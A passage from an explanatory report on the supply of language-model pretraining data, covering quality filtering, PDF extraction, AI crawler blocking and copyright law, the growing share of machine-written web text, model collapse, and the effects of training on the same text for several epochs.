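where *C* is training compute. At the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this comes to about 70 percent. That is a long extrapolation, and it applies to a pool that other researchers had already cleaned, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of raw web text is worth using. The shift was also much more gradual when the researchers kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer, which is closer to what developers do when they overtrain.

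Mohri and colleagues applied five filters of different strictness to 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, including the raw text, for many passes. The smallest models did worst when trained on the raw text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with it, even though the researchers measured error on clean English text.

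A sufficiently large model also performed better when the researchers added extra web pages with the words in random order to the original training sample. A scrambled page still places "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn from it that the two are connected. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn junk without disturbing what it learns from good text, while a small model does not.

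Filters are not obsolete yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would start to produce better models than a rule-filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. They projected this from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues more moderately that filters are valuable mainly for removing bad text at scale, because a tiny selection of excellent text lacks variety.

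None of these filters checks whether a page is true. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages giving the wrong capital of France would teach a model of any size the wrong capital. They looked for web pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. An error that appears in only a few documents, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", has no majority of correct pages to outweigh it, and a looser filter would admit more errors like this.

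A developer with more compute can enlarge a corpus without crawling new pages, by loosening the filter on old snapshots to admit pages that the previous model's developers rejected. The next corpus could then contain a lot of text that has been in the archive for years but that the previous model wasn't trained on.

### Useful text that filters discard

Filters also remove text for reasons that have little to do with quality. One rule Mohri and colleagues tested keeps only pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "and". It removed half the tokens in their sample, including well-written pages in other languages. FineWeb-Edu has a smaller share of text on business, law, entertainment and travel than FineWeb because its makers asked for material suited to schools.

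Expert writing can be undervalued for a similar reason. Hugging Face tried a classifier that favored advanced academic material and found it barely better than no filter. The team suspected this was because none of its tests required graduate-level knowledge. If so, the experiment could not have detected the value of such text.

In smaller languages, the best tenth of the text may be too little to train on. Hugging Face could not test its strictest selections of PDFs in Arabic or Chinese because the selections contained too few tokens, although neither is a small language. For languages with much less text, even a moderately strict filter can leave almost nothing, so developers have to accept a lower standard or repeat the text more often.

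PDFs are the clearest example of good text that developers overlooked. By early 2025, the Hugging Face team believed it had effectively exhausted the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl. The archive also held more than a billion PDFs, which most open projects had ignored. They make up only about 0.6 percent of its files but include long reports, manuals and research papers.

PDFs are also hard to use. A web page marks its headings and paragraphs, while a PDF mostly records where to draw each character, so a program has to work out the order of the columns and which lines belong together. Many PDFs are scans that contain no stored text. Hugging Face trained a classifier to send scanned files to a model that reads text from images, and used a program that needs less computation for the rest. The image-reading model sometimes produced fluent, made-up paragraphs for blank pages, which the team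 had to find and remove.

With copies and spam removed, FinePDFs contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on Italian text. In tests with small models, FinePDFs matched a combination of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM text, and a mixture of all three did better still. Outside English, FinePDFs beat Hugging Face's web corpus in three of the four languages tested, with Russian the exception. Its documents are about twice as long as those in other corpora, which makes them useful for training models to handle long texts.

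*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extracting tens of millions of PDFs because specialized text in fields such as medicine and law is scarce on the open web.

The 3 trillion tokens in FinePDFs are about 7 percent of what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on, a useful addition but not enough to sustain growth for long. Common Crawl used to cut off every file at 1 megabyte, which left a quarter of the PDFs in one 2023 snapshot incomplete. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried to download 303 million such files again from their original addresses and obtained 137 million usable ones. The success rate was much lower for older snapshots because many links no longer worked, so the project might have recovered more if it had started earlier.

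## How the web open to crawlers is changing

A crawl of the web in 2026 yields different text from a crawl in 2019, even if the crawler works the same way. More site owners now block AI crawlers, so new crawls miss some text that older ones captured. Language models have also written or edited about a quarter of the pages that crawlers can still collect. These changes affect what developers can add to the text they already have and how useful that older text is to them.

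### How a site turns a crawler away

Sites usually restrict crawlers with a small text file called robots.txt, kept at a standard address. It lists which parts of the site each crawler should stay out of. A newspaper can use it to bar GPTBot from every page while admitting Google's search crawler. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes an alternative, robots.txt also can't distinguish training from search indexing, state a price, or verify that a crawler calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

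Terms of service are a site's conditions of use, written in ordinary prose. An owner can use them to forbid AI training and allow everything else. They may support a lawsuit, but most crawlers don't read them. A site can also set its server to refuse requests from crawlers it recognizes, which works whether or not the crawler follows the site's rules.

Sites have to block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, separately from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If a site blocks only GPTBot, its pages can still reach OpenAI through Common Crawl's archive.

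### How much text sites have restricted

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how quickly site owners began to object. They picked the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each of three open corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), about 3,950 sites in all. For comparison, they drew 10,000 sites at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to retrieve monthly copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of seven organizations from the whole site: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

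In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from restricted sites. By April 2024, after OpenAI and Google had announced names that sites could use to bar them from collecting training data, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and for news sites in that group to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted far more text, with 45 percent of C4's tokens coming from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use.

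All of this text is still in C4, because the 2019 snapshot predates these restrictions. Developers who have a copy can still train on it. The figures are estimates of how much of C4 a crawler that follows the restrictions could not collect again.

They also overstate the loss to any one developer, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one organization. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens, while sites that barred Common Crawl held 13.3 percent. Nearly half of the text closed to OpenAI's crawlers was therefore still open to Common Crawl's. A few large sites may account for much of this gap, since Longpre and colleagues calculate that 83 percent of sites that bar any of the other organizations also bar Common Crawl.

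More recent studies find the same contrast between prominent and ordinary sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular sites, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. The largest study, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), covers 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains.

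| Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sources of three corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 26.5% |
| Random sites from the same corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 3.4% |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | 60.0% bar at least one AI crawler |
| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | 9.1% bar at least one AI crawler |
| Million most popular sites | August and September 2025 | 10.6% bar GPTBot, 9.5% bar CCBot |
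| Five national domains (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) |

Lawenda's rates are somewhat too low because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which has no pages from sites that have always blocked it. To measure how much this left out, he also checked a random sample of 10,000 addresses from the Slovak registry. His lists had missed about a third of the Slovak sites that opt out of AI training. Even in the registry sample, only 4.3 percent of reachable sites opted out.

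Longpre and colleagues predicted that sites holding another 7 to 11 percent of the text from the largest sources would restrict crawlers' access to it by April 2025. The later studies can't confirm this because they count sites rather than the amount of text they hold.

### Blocking by default

Many site owners don't write their robots.txt because the service that hosts or delivers their site does it for them. On the Czech list, these services' default settings produced 78 percent of the opt-outs. Lawenda found that a default opt-out stays in place on 60 to 95 percent of a service's sites, whereas at most 2.1 percent of owners turn on an opt-out that is off by default. A few companies can therefore change the supply of text more than millions of individual owners do.

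Cloudflare is the most important of the companies that sit between websites and their visitors. It handles about 20 percent of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Before July 2025, it let AI crawlers in unless a site's owner objected. It then announced a system in which crawlers need permission (Cloudflare, 2025). Lawenda describes a narrower change, in which Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare enforces the owner's choice in its own network, so studies that only read robots.txt files can miss these blocks.

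Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) divides crawlers by purpose into search, agents and training. The company announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block agent and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for all new domains, and continue to admit search crawlers. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting customers' robots.txt files to match their settings.

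Crawlers that serve both search and training are harder to classify. Few sites can do without traffic from Google, and those that barred its search crawler held only 1 percent of the tokens from C4's largest sources. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) describes a plan under which a site that blocks training would also block Googlebot and Microsoft's BingBot. That would put pressure on Google to use separate crawlers, but owners who depend on search traffic could allow training instead.

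Cloudflare also lets sites charge crawlers for access. Under its Pay Per Crawl scheme, a site sets a price and turns away crawlers that don't agree to pay. Campbell (2026) reports in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* that Pay Per Use is replacing it. Such a scheme matters mainly for sites too small to negotiate their own licensing deals, as large publishers can.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

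In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had misled publishers. According to his investigation, its archives contained paywalled articles and still held material that publishers had asked it to remove. The search tool on its website showed no entries for some of these publishers, although their pages remained in the files that AI companies download.

Rich Skrenta, the foundation's executive director, denied that it had lied. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), he writes that CCBot obeys robots.txt, never logs in to a site and doesn't evade access restrictions. A crawler can follow these rules and still collect paywalled articles, because some publishers send the full text and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it. If the crawler doesn't run that code, it collects the whole article.

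Skrenta says the foundation can't remove material from its archive files after publication without breaking the files' integrity. Instead, it filters the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He attributes the empty search results to the way the indexes work.

The two men disagree about whether Common Crawl was honest with publishers, but Skrenta's account confirms that text stays in the old files after a removal request. The request changes what Common Crawl collects next and what its search tools show, but a developer who downloads the old files in bulk for training still gets the text.

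### What the law allows in late 2026

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which allows copying without permission for some purposes. No appeals court has decided this for generative AI. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes two June 2025 rulings in which California judges sided with developers. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that large amounts of AI-written work could harm authors enough to change the result.

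The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, in September 2026. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on summaries written by Westlaw, the service it hoped to replace. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. However, the court counted damage to a market for licensing training data as harm, and web publishers can make the same argument.

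In the New York cases against OpenAI, the company asked the court on 4 September to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) had found no decision by 5 November. The court has already weakened robots.txt as a legal tool by dismissing the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI illegally circumvented its robots.txt files. The judge reasoned that such a file is a request and doesn't control access, according to Mondaq's *In Re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

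Technical barriers may have more legal force. *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a wave of lawsuits that treat bypassing anti-bot systems as circumvention. Their prospects have been mixed. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google search results, but allowed Google to refile (Techdirt, *dmca 1201*).

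The European Union permits text and data mining of any lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires model providers to respect these reservations. A line in robots.txt can therefore have legal effect in Europe, even if it is only a request in New York.

In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered AI training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treats training as involving reproduction of protected works. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he concludes that the mining exception generally permits training if access was lawful and the rightholder has not opted out. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Szpunar advised it not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence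 that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules*, expect a ruling in the coming months.

The supply of text could depend more on how an owner may opt out than on whether the exception covers training. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) interprets the opinion as supporting opt-outs written in plain language in a site's terms. Lawenda estimates that fewer than one site in a thousand explicitly refuses AI training or text mining on its terms page, so the change would be small if only those refusals counted. Far more text could be affected if general bans on crawling also counted, since sites with restrictive terms supplied 45 percent of C4.

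### Whether blocking favors old snapshots

A site that started blocking CCBot in 2024 keeps its later pages out of Common Crawl, but its pages from 2015 stay in the old snapshots. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues expect restrictions to bias training data toward older text. Developers would then have another reason to keep the text they already hold, in line with premise 4, and they might also use it more.

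The argument is sound for the sites that block crawlers, but those sites supply a small part of the web's text. On the 2024 figures, a new crawl of the sites in C4 that obeyed every restriction would have lost about 5 percent of the tokens. The loss is much larger for news, where old snapshots may be the only free source of a publisher's articles. A developer who wants to keep the share of news in the mix constant would have to repeat old articles, pay for new ones or accept less reputable sources.

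Old text can't substitute for new text on recent events, software or laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both report crawling until the middle of 2026, so they are not relying only on their archives. A chatbot can meet some of this need without further training by looking up current pages when a user asks a question. Sites are more willing to admit crawlers that do these lookups. In the 2025 study of the million most popular sites, 6.5 percent barred OpenAI's lookup crawler, while 10.6 percent barred GPTBot, its training crawler.

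Old archives also carry legal risk. Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, according to The Rio Times. US courts can also order infringing copies destroyed. The Bartz, Kadrey and ROSS rulings concerned books and legal summaries, so none tested a web archive. In Europe, a publisher could argue that each new training run makes fresh copies of an old page, so an opt-out added in 2026 should cover a page collected in 2015. If courts accepted that, opt-outs would restrict the use of archives as well as new crawls.

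For now, blocking does more to slow the growth of corpora than to change what developers do with the text they hold.

### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of machine-written text. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on about 24 percent of pages in the latest snapshot. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate includes articles that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so the share of pages written entirely by machines is lower.

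The researchers used two detectors. The open version of Pangram is a classifier trained on labeled examples of human and machine text. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because machine text tends to be more predictable. They used Binoculars only on pages with some English, since it detected just 15 percent of machine text in other languages.

Both detectors make many mistakes. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran them on snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. On labeled test texts, it detected about 73 percent of fully machine-written English but only 36 percent of machine-written text in other languages.

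With known error rates, the true share can be estimated from the share of pages flagged:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If Pangram flagged 27 percent of English-only pages, for example, the true share would be (27 − 4.5) ÷ (73 − 4.5), or about 33 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a version in which the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site.

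| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

The estimate for other languages is the weakest, because the test texts covered few of them and came from older models. The two detectors also tend to miss the same pages, but the corrections assume they miss different ones, so the overall estimate is probably slightly too low.

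The machine-written share among newly published pages should be higher than 24 percent, because each snapshot also includes older pages. Dolezal and colleagues' figure of 35 percent for new material fits this. Visokay and colleagues also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. That is harder to reconcile with their own finding. A stable share among new articles would still raise the overall share as new pages replaced old ones, but it wouldn't explain why the overall share rose faster than before. The faster growth may have come from other kinds of pages, such as shops and company sites.

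Blocking makes the problem worse, because the sites that block crawlers most often seem to be those with the least machine-written text. For example, most reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, and an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from 2025, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in only about 9 percent. A crawler that obeys robots.txt therefore collects a larger share of its text from small businesses and minor sites, where machine-written text is spreading fastest.

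Quality filters may not correct this. The *Olmo 3* classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so it could well favor pages that read like chatbot output. At the error rates above, filtering English-only pages with the Pangram detector would lower the machine-written share from 33 percent to about 12 percent, but it would also remove 4.5 percent of the human pages.

### Model collapse

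When one model's output enters the training data of the next, errors can build up over generations until the models produce repetitive or meaningless text. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error. First, a model trains on a limited sample, which misses some of what the previous model could have written. Second, the model may not be able to represent the patterns in that sample exactly. Third, the training procedure finds only an approximate fit.

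Sampling alone can erase rare knowledge. Suppose that one page in a million mentions a certain medieval village, and that each model learns the frequency in its training text perfectly, then writes a million pages for its successor. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of the first model's pages mentions the village, in which case no later model can learn of it. After ten generations, the chance that the village has disappeared is about 84 percent. Common subjects survive much longer, so the text becomes less varied before it becomes obviously bad.

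In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues studied this process with each model training on its predecessor's output instead of the earlier data. They found that rare content disappeared first and that the models drifted further and further from the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded the same year by adding each model's output to the human text instead of replacing earlier data, and the error stopped growing.

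A simplified case shows why the difference is so large. Let the "text" be batches of numbers drawn from a bell curve of fixed width, and let the model learn only their average. Call the first model's expected squared error 1. Under replacement, each new model adds another random error of the same size, so the total after *t* models is *t*. Under accumulation, model *t* averages *t* batches. The random error in the newest batch is divided by *t*, and its square by *t*². The total is

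1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Models trained so far | Replacement | Accumulation | All batches from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By the hundredth model, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is human, yet the error remains bounded. The machine-written batches never bring the error below its starting point, because they add no information about the original curve. The same amount of new human data would have reduced the error a hundredfold.

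This may partly explain why researchers still disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulation only delays collapse, and others who find that the error levels off even when each model trains on only a sample of the accumulated data. Researchers who expected more data to bring improvement can see a lasting penalty as collapse, while those who feared unlimited decline can see it as stability. The mathematical conditions also matter, as *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites proofs that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain assumptions about the model. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) looks for the exact boundary for a model that has to learn the curve's width as well as its average.

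*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a setup meant to be more realistic, in which each generation receives some new human text while the human share of the data falls. But a model also regenerates the entire previous dataset in every round, so the original human text survives only in repeatedly regenerated copies. Developers have no reason to do this when they can keep the original files.

What developers do is much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. DeepSeek built its V4 corpus on top of the previous one, and open projects train on snapshots going back to 2013. Web text also differs from the text in the experiments in ways that probably help. Its machine-written portion comes from many models rather than one, people choose what to publish and often correct it, and most new pages still contain no detectable machine writing. A developer who trained only on the newest snapshots would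 move closer to replacement, and closer still each year if the machine-written share kept rising.

Web snapshots from before 2022 have an advantage over newer crawls because their dates alone show that people wrote almost all of the text. Developers can filter newer pages for AI-generated text, but no current detector could provide the same certainty.

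## Training on the same text several times

When new text runs short, a developer can train again on text it already has. Each full pass over a corpus is called an epoch. The *Olmo 3* developers trained on their code collection for about three epochs, and OpenAI did the same with WebText for GPT-3, but each collection was a small part of the training mix. If the supply of new web pages falls far behind demand, developers may have to repeat most of the mix.

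### From learning to memorizing

A single pass over a text leaves much of it unlearned, because each training step changes the model's parameters only slightly. On a second pass over the 2015 article on apple trees, a model can still get better at predicting what people write about pruning, both in that article and on other gardening pages.

The article also contains details that occur nowhere else, such as a typing error or the name of the gardener's neighbor. Learning these lowers the model's error on the article but doesn't help it predict other pages. After many passes the model has learned most of the general patterns, and further improvement on the training text comes mainly from memorizing these details. Its error on new text levels off and then rises, which researchers call overfitting. A larger model can store more details, so it overfits sooner on the same text.

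### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In their largest comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on about 178 billion tokens each, one using only new text and the other making four passes through 44 billion unique tokens. The second model's error on held-out text was 0.5 percent higher. Smaller models' scores on 19 language tasks did not drop noticeably until after about four passes.

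The formula that served earlier to compare strict and loose filters comes from these runs. It converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text, called effective data:

*D̂* = *U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

*D̂* is the effective data. As before, *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of passes after the first, so four epochs means *R* = 3. *R*\* is a constant fitted to the training runs, and a higher value means repeated text stays useful for more passes. The number e is about 2.718.

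The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is *δ*, the second pass is worth (1 − *δ*) × *U*, the third (1 − *δ*)² × *U*, and so on. Adding these up, with an approximation that holds when *δ* is small, gives the formula, with *R*\* = (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. Muennighoff and colleagues found an *R*\* of 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the last. For 4 and 16 epochs, the formula gives

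*U* × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))] ≈ 3.7 × *U*

*U* × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−15/15.39))] ≈ 10.6 × *U*

Four passes are therefore worth almost as much as one pass over four times as much text, while sixteen are worth about two-thirds of one pass over sixteen times as much. However long the training continues, the total can't exceed 16.4 × *U*.

Other researchers have since fitted the same formula to different runs and found different constants. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.4 for ordinary dense models. Lovelace and colleagues found 7.8 in their own experiments and 23.8 when they refitted the formula to the 2023 runs, including some that Muennighoff and colleagues had left out.

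| Runs behind the constant | *R*\* | Value of 4 epochs | Value of 16 epochs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dense models | 4.4 | 3.2 × *U* | 5.3 × *U* | 5.4 × *U* |
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual settings | 7.8 | 3.5 × *U* | 7.6 × *U* | 8.8 × *U* |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, original fit | 15.4 | 3.7 × *U* | 10.6 × *U* | 16.4 × *U* |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted | 23.8 | 3.8 × *U* | 12.1 × *U* | 24.8 × *U* |

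The value of training for four epochs hardly depends on the constant, but the value of training for sixteen more than doubles from the lowest constant to the highest. This is why "up to four epochs" has held up better as a rule of thumb than any estimate that allows more.

### When another pass makes the model worse

In this formula, every extra pass helps at least a little, but real models can get worse with more passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for up to 16 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher error than the single pass. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw such failures, but before fitting their formula they excluded the ones they could identify.

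Lovelace and colleagues proposed a correction in May 2026. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula takes the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and adds a penalty:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the total number of training tokens including repeats, and *P* is a fitted constant, about 0.023 in these experiments. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, the penalty is about 0.07 at four epochs and 0.35 at sixteen. With ten billion unique tokens, both penalties are a tenth as large. For comparison, under the corrected Chinchilla formula, Gopher's limited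 data adds about 0.13 to its loss.

This version accounts for 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants fits even better. In that version, doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended that a developer with limited text put most additional compute into more epochs and keep the model fairly small. The correction reverses this advice past a certain point, where Lovelace and colleagues recommend training a larger model for fewer epochs. They tested this by using each formula to choose a model for the same text and compute, then training those models. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better.

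| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that the 2023 analysis used in the underlying Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken them from another team's experiments, and they fit Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the 2023 runs, the older formula also favored larger models and fewer epochs.

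Whether larger models need fewer epochs depends on how much unique text they get. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion unique tokens, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. In another experiment, they increased the amount of unique text in proportion to model size, and the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. If a developer's corpus has stopped growing, each larger model will therefore benefit less from repetition than the last.

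### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Overfitting also depends on the training method. The most effective remedy in these studies is weight decay, an old technique that shrinks all the model's parameters slightly toward zero at every training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that occur in thousands of passages do this constantly, but a detail from one passage does it only when that passage is repeated, so the detail's effect on the parameters fades between repeats.

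Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model could get with limited text and unlimited compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for these larger models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. At the learning rate they used, this shrinks the parameters by about 0.3 percent at each training step instead of 0.01 percent. With weight decay tuned, larger models were consistently better.

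The researchers also trained ensembles, which are groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Each model memorizes somewhat different details, and averaging the predictions cancels some of the resulting errors. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat their estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

Kim and colleagues measure the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. Their main figures, 2.29 for strong weight decay and 5.17 for weight decay combined with ensembles, are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The best single model they trained reached 2.09, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reached 3.75.

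An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. The researchers avoided this through distillation. They had such an ensemble generate text, then trained a single small model, no larger than one member, on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Model collapse did not occur, probably because the original text stayed in the mixture.

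Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, at a setting of 1.0, reduced the repetition penalty by about 70 percent. With 250 million unique tokens, it was clearly worthwhile at 10¹⁹ operations, where perplexity fell from 23.1 to 20.3. But it raised the loss of models that made only one pass through their text, so developers with plenty of new text have little reason to use it. It might also make a model miss some rare facts, since a fact that appears on only one page is hard to tell from an accidental detail during training. Average loss and the three general tests that Kim and colleagues used would hardly reveal this.

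### Hiding words, and diffusion language models

A developer can also alter the text slightly on each pass so the model never trains on exactly the same passage twice. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, replaced random tokens with a blank marker and trained models to predict the next token from both the original and the damaged passage. A model can't rely on memorized wording if part of it is missing. They tested this on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 400 million unique tokens and already using strong weight decay.

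Hiding tokens lowered the loss at every model size, and the reduction grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the two largest. The researchers estimate that the method has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires a second calculation for every passage, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than compute. The evidence from tests is weaker. The largest improvement, 10 percentage points, was on a set of yes-or-no questions where the model trained without the method had scored below chance.

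The same experiments show that a shortage of text hurts large models more. The difference in loss between models trained on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widened as the models grew. In the Chinchilla formula, this difference is the same for every model size. Unlike a large model, a small one can't absorb everything in the larger corpus, so it benefits less from the extra text.

Xu and colleagues took the idea of hiding tokens from diffusion language models. Most language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks over several rounds, and it trains by predicting a random share of a passage's tokens that have been hidden. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model gets a new task each time it sees the same passage. Studies in 2025 found that diffusion models did better than left-to-right models when both trained repeatedly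 on limited text, which suggested that developers could get by with less data if they switched to diffusion models.

Those studies used the usual weight decay for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with models of 257 million parameters and then increased the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
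| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of the reported advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that were overfitting. The ordinary model's small lead in the second row doesn't show that it is better, because a diffusion model's figure is an upper limit on its loss. The two kinds of model also performed similarly at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Diffusion models may have other advantages, but these results give a developer who is short of text little reason to switch.

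### Repeating only part of the mix

Developers usually repeat their scarcest or best material and mix it with text the model has not seen. Sedova and colleagues studied this by training models on a limited amount of German mixed with an unlimited supply of English. The models could go through the German text 15 to 20 times before their predictions of German got worse, many more times than when the whole corpus is repeated. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower error than smaller ones.

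The study measured how well the models learned the scarce material, which may understate the harm from repetition. Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with the same amount of new text and found that new text was always better. When half of a training run consisted of a sample repeated eight times, the harm was measurable at every model size they tested, though on web text it was a third smaller for a model with 1.2 billion parameters than for one with 45 million. Repeating the sample twice did almost no harm.

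The order of repetition and the type of text also matter. Repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row worked far worse than finishing the whole corpus before starting again. Program code lost its value faster than prose, and books kept theirs longest. The result for code is inconvenient for developers because code is among the text they already repeat.

### How far the results apply to the largest models

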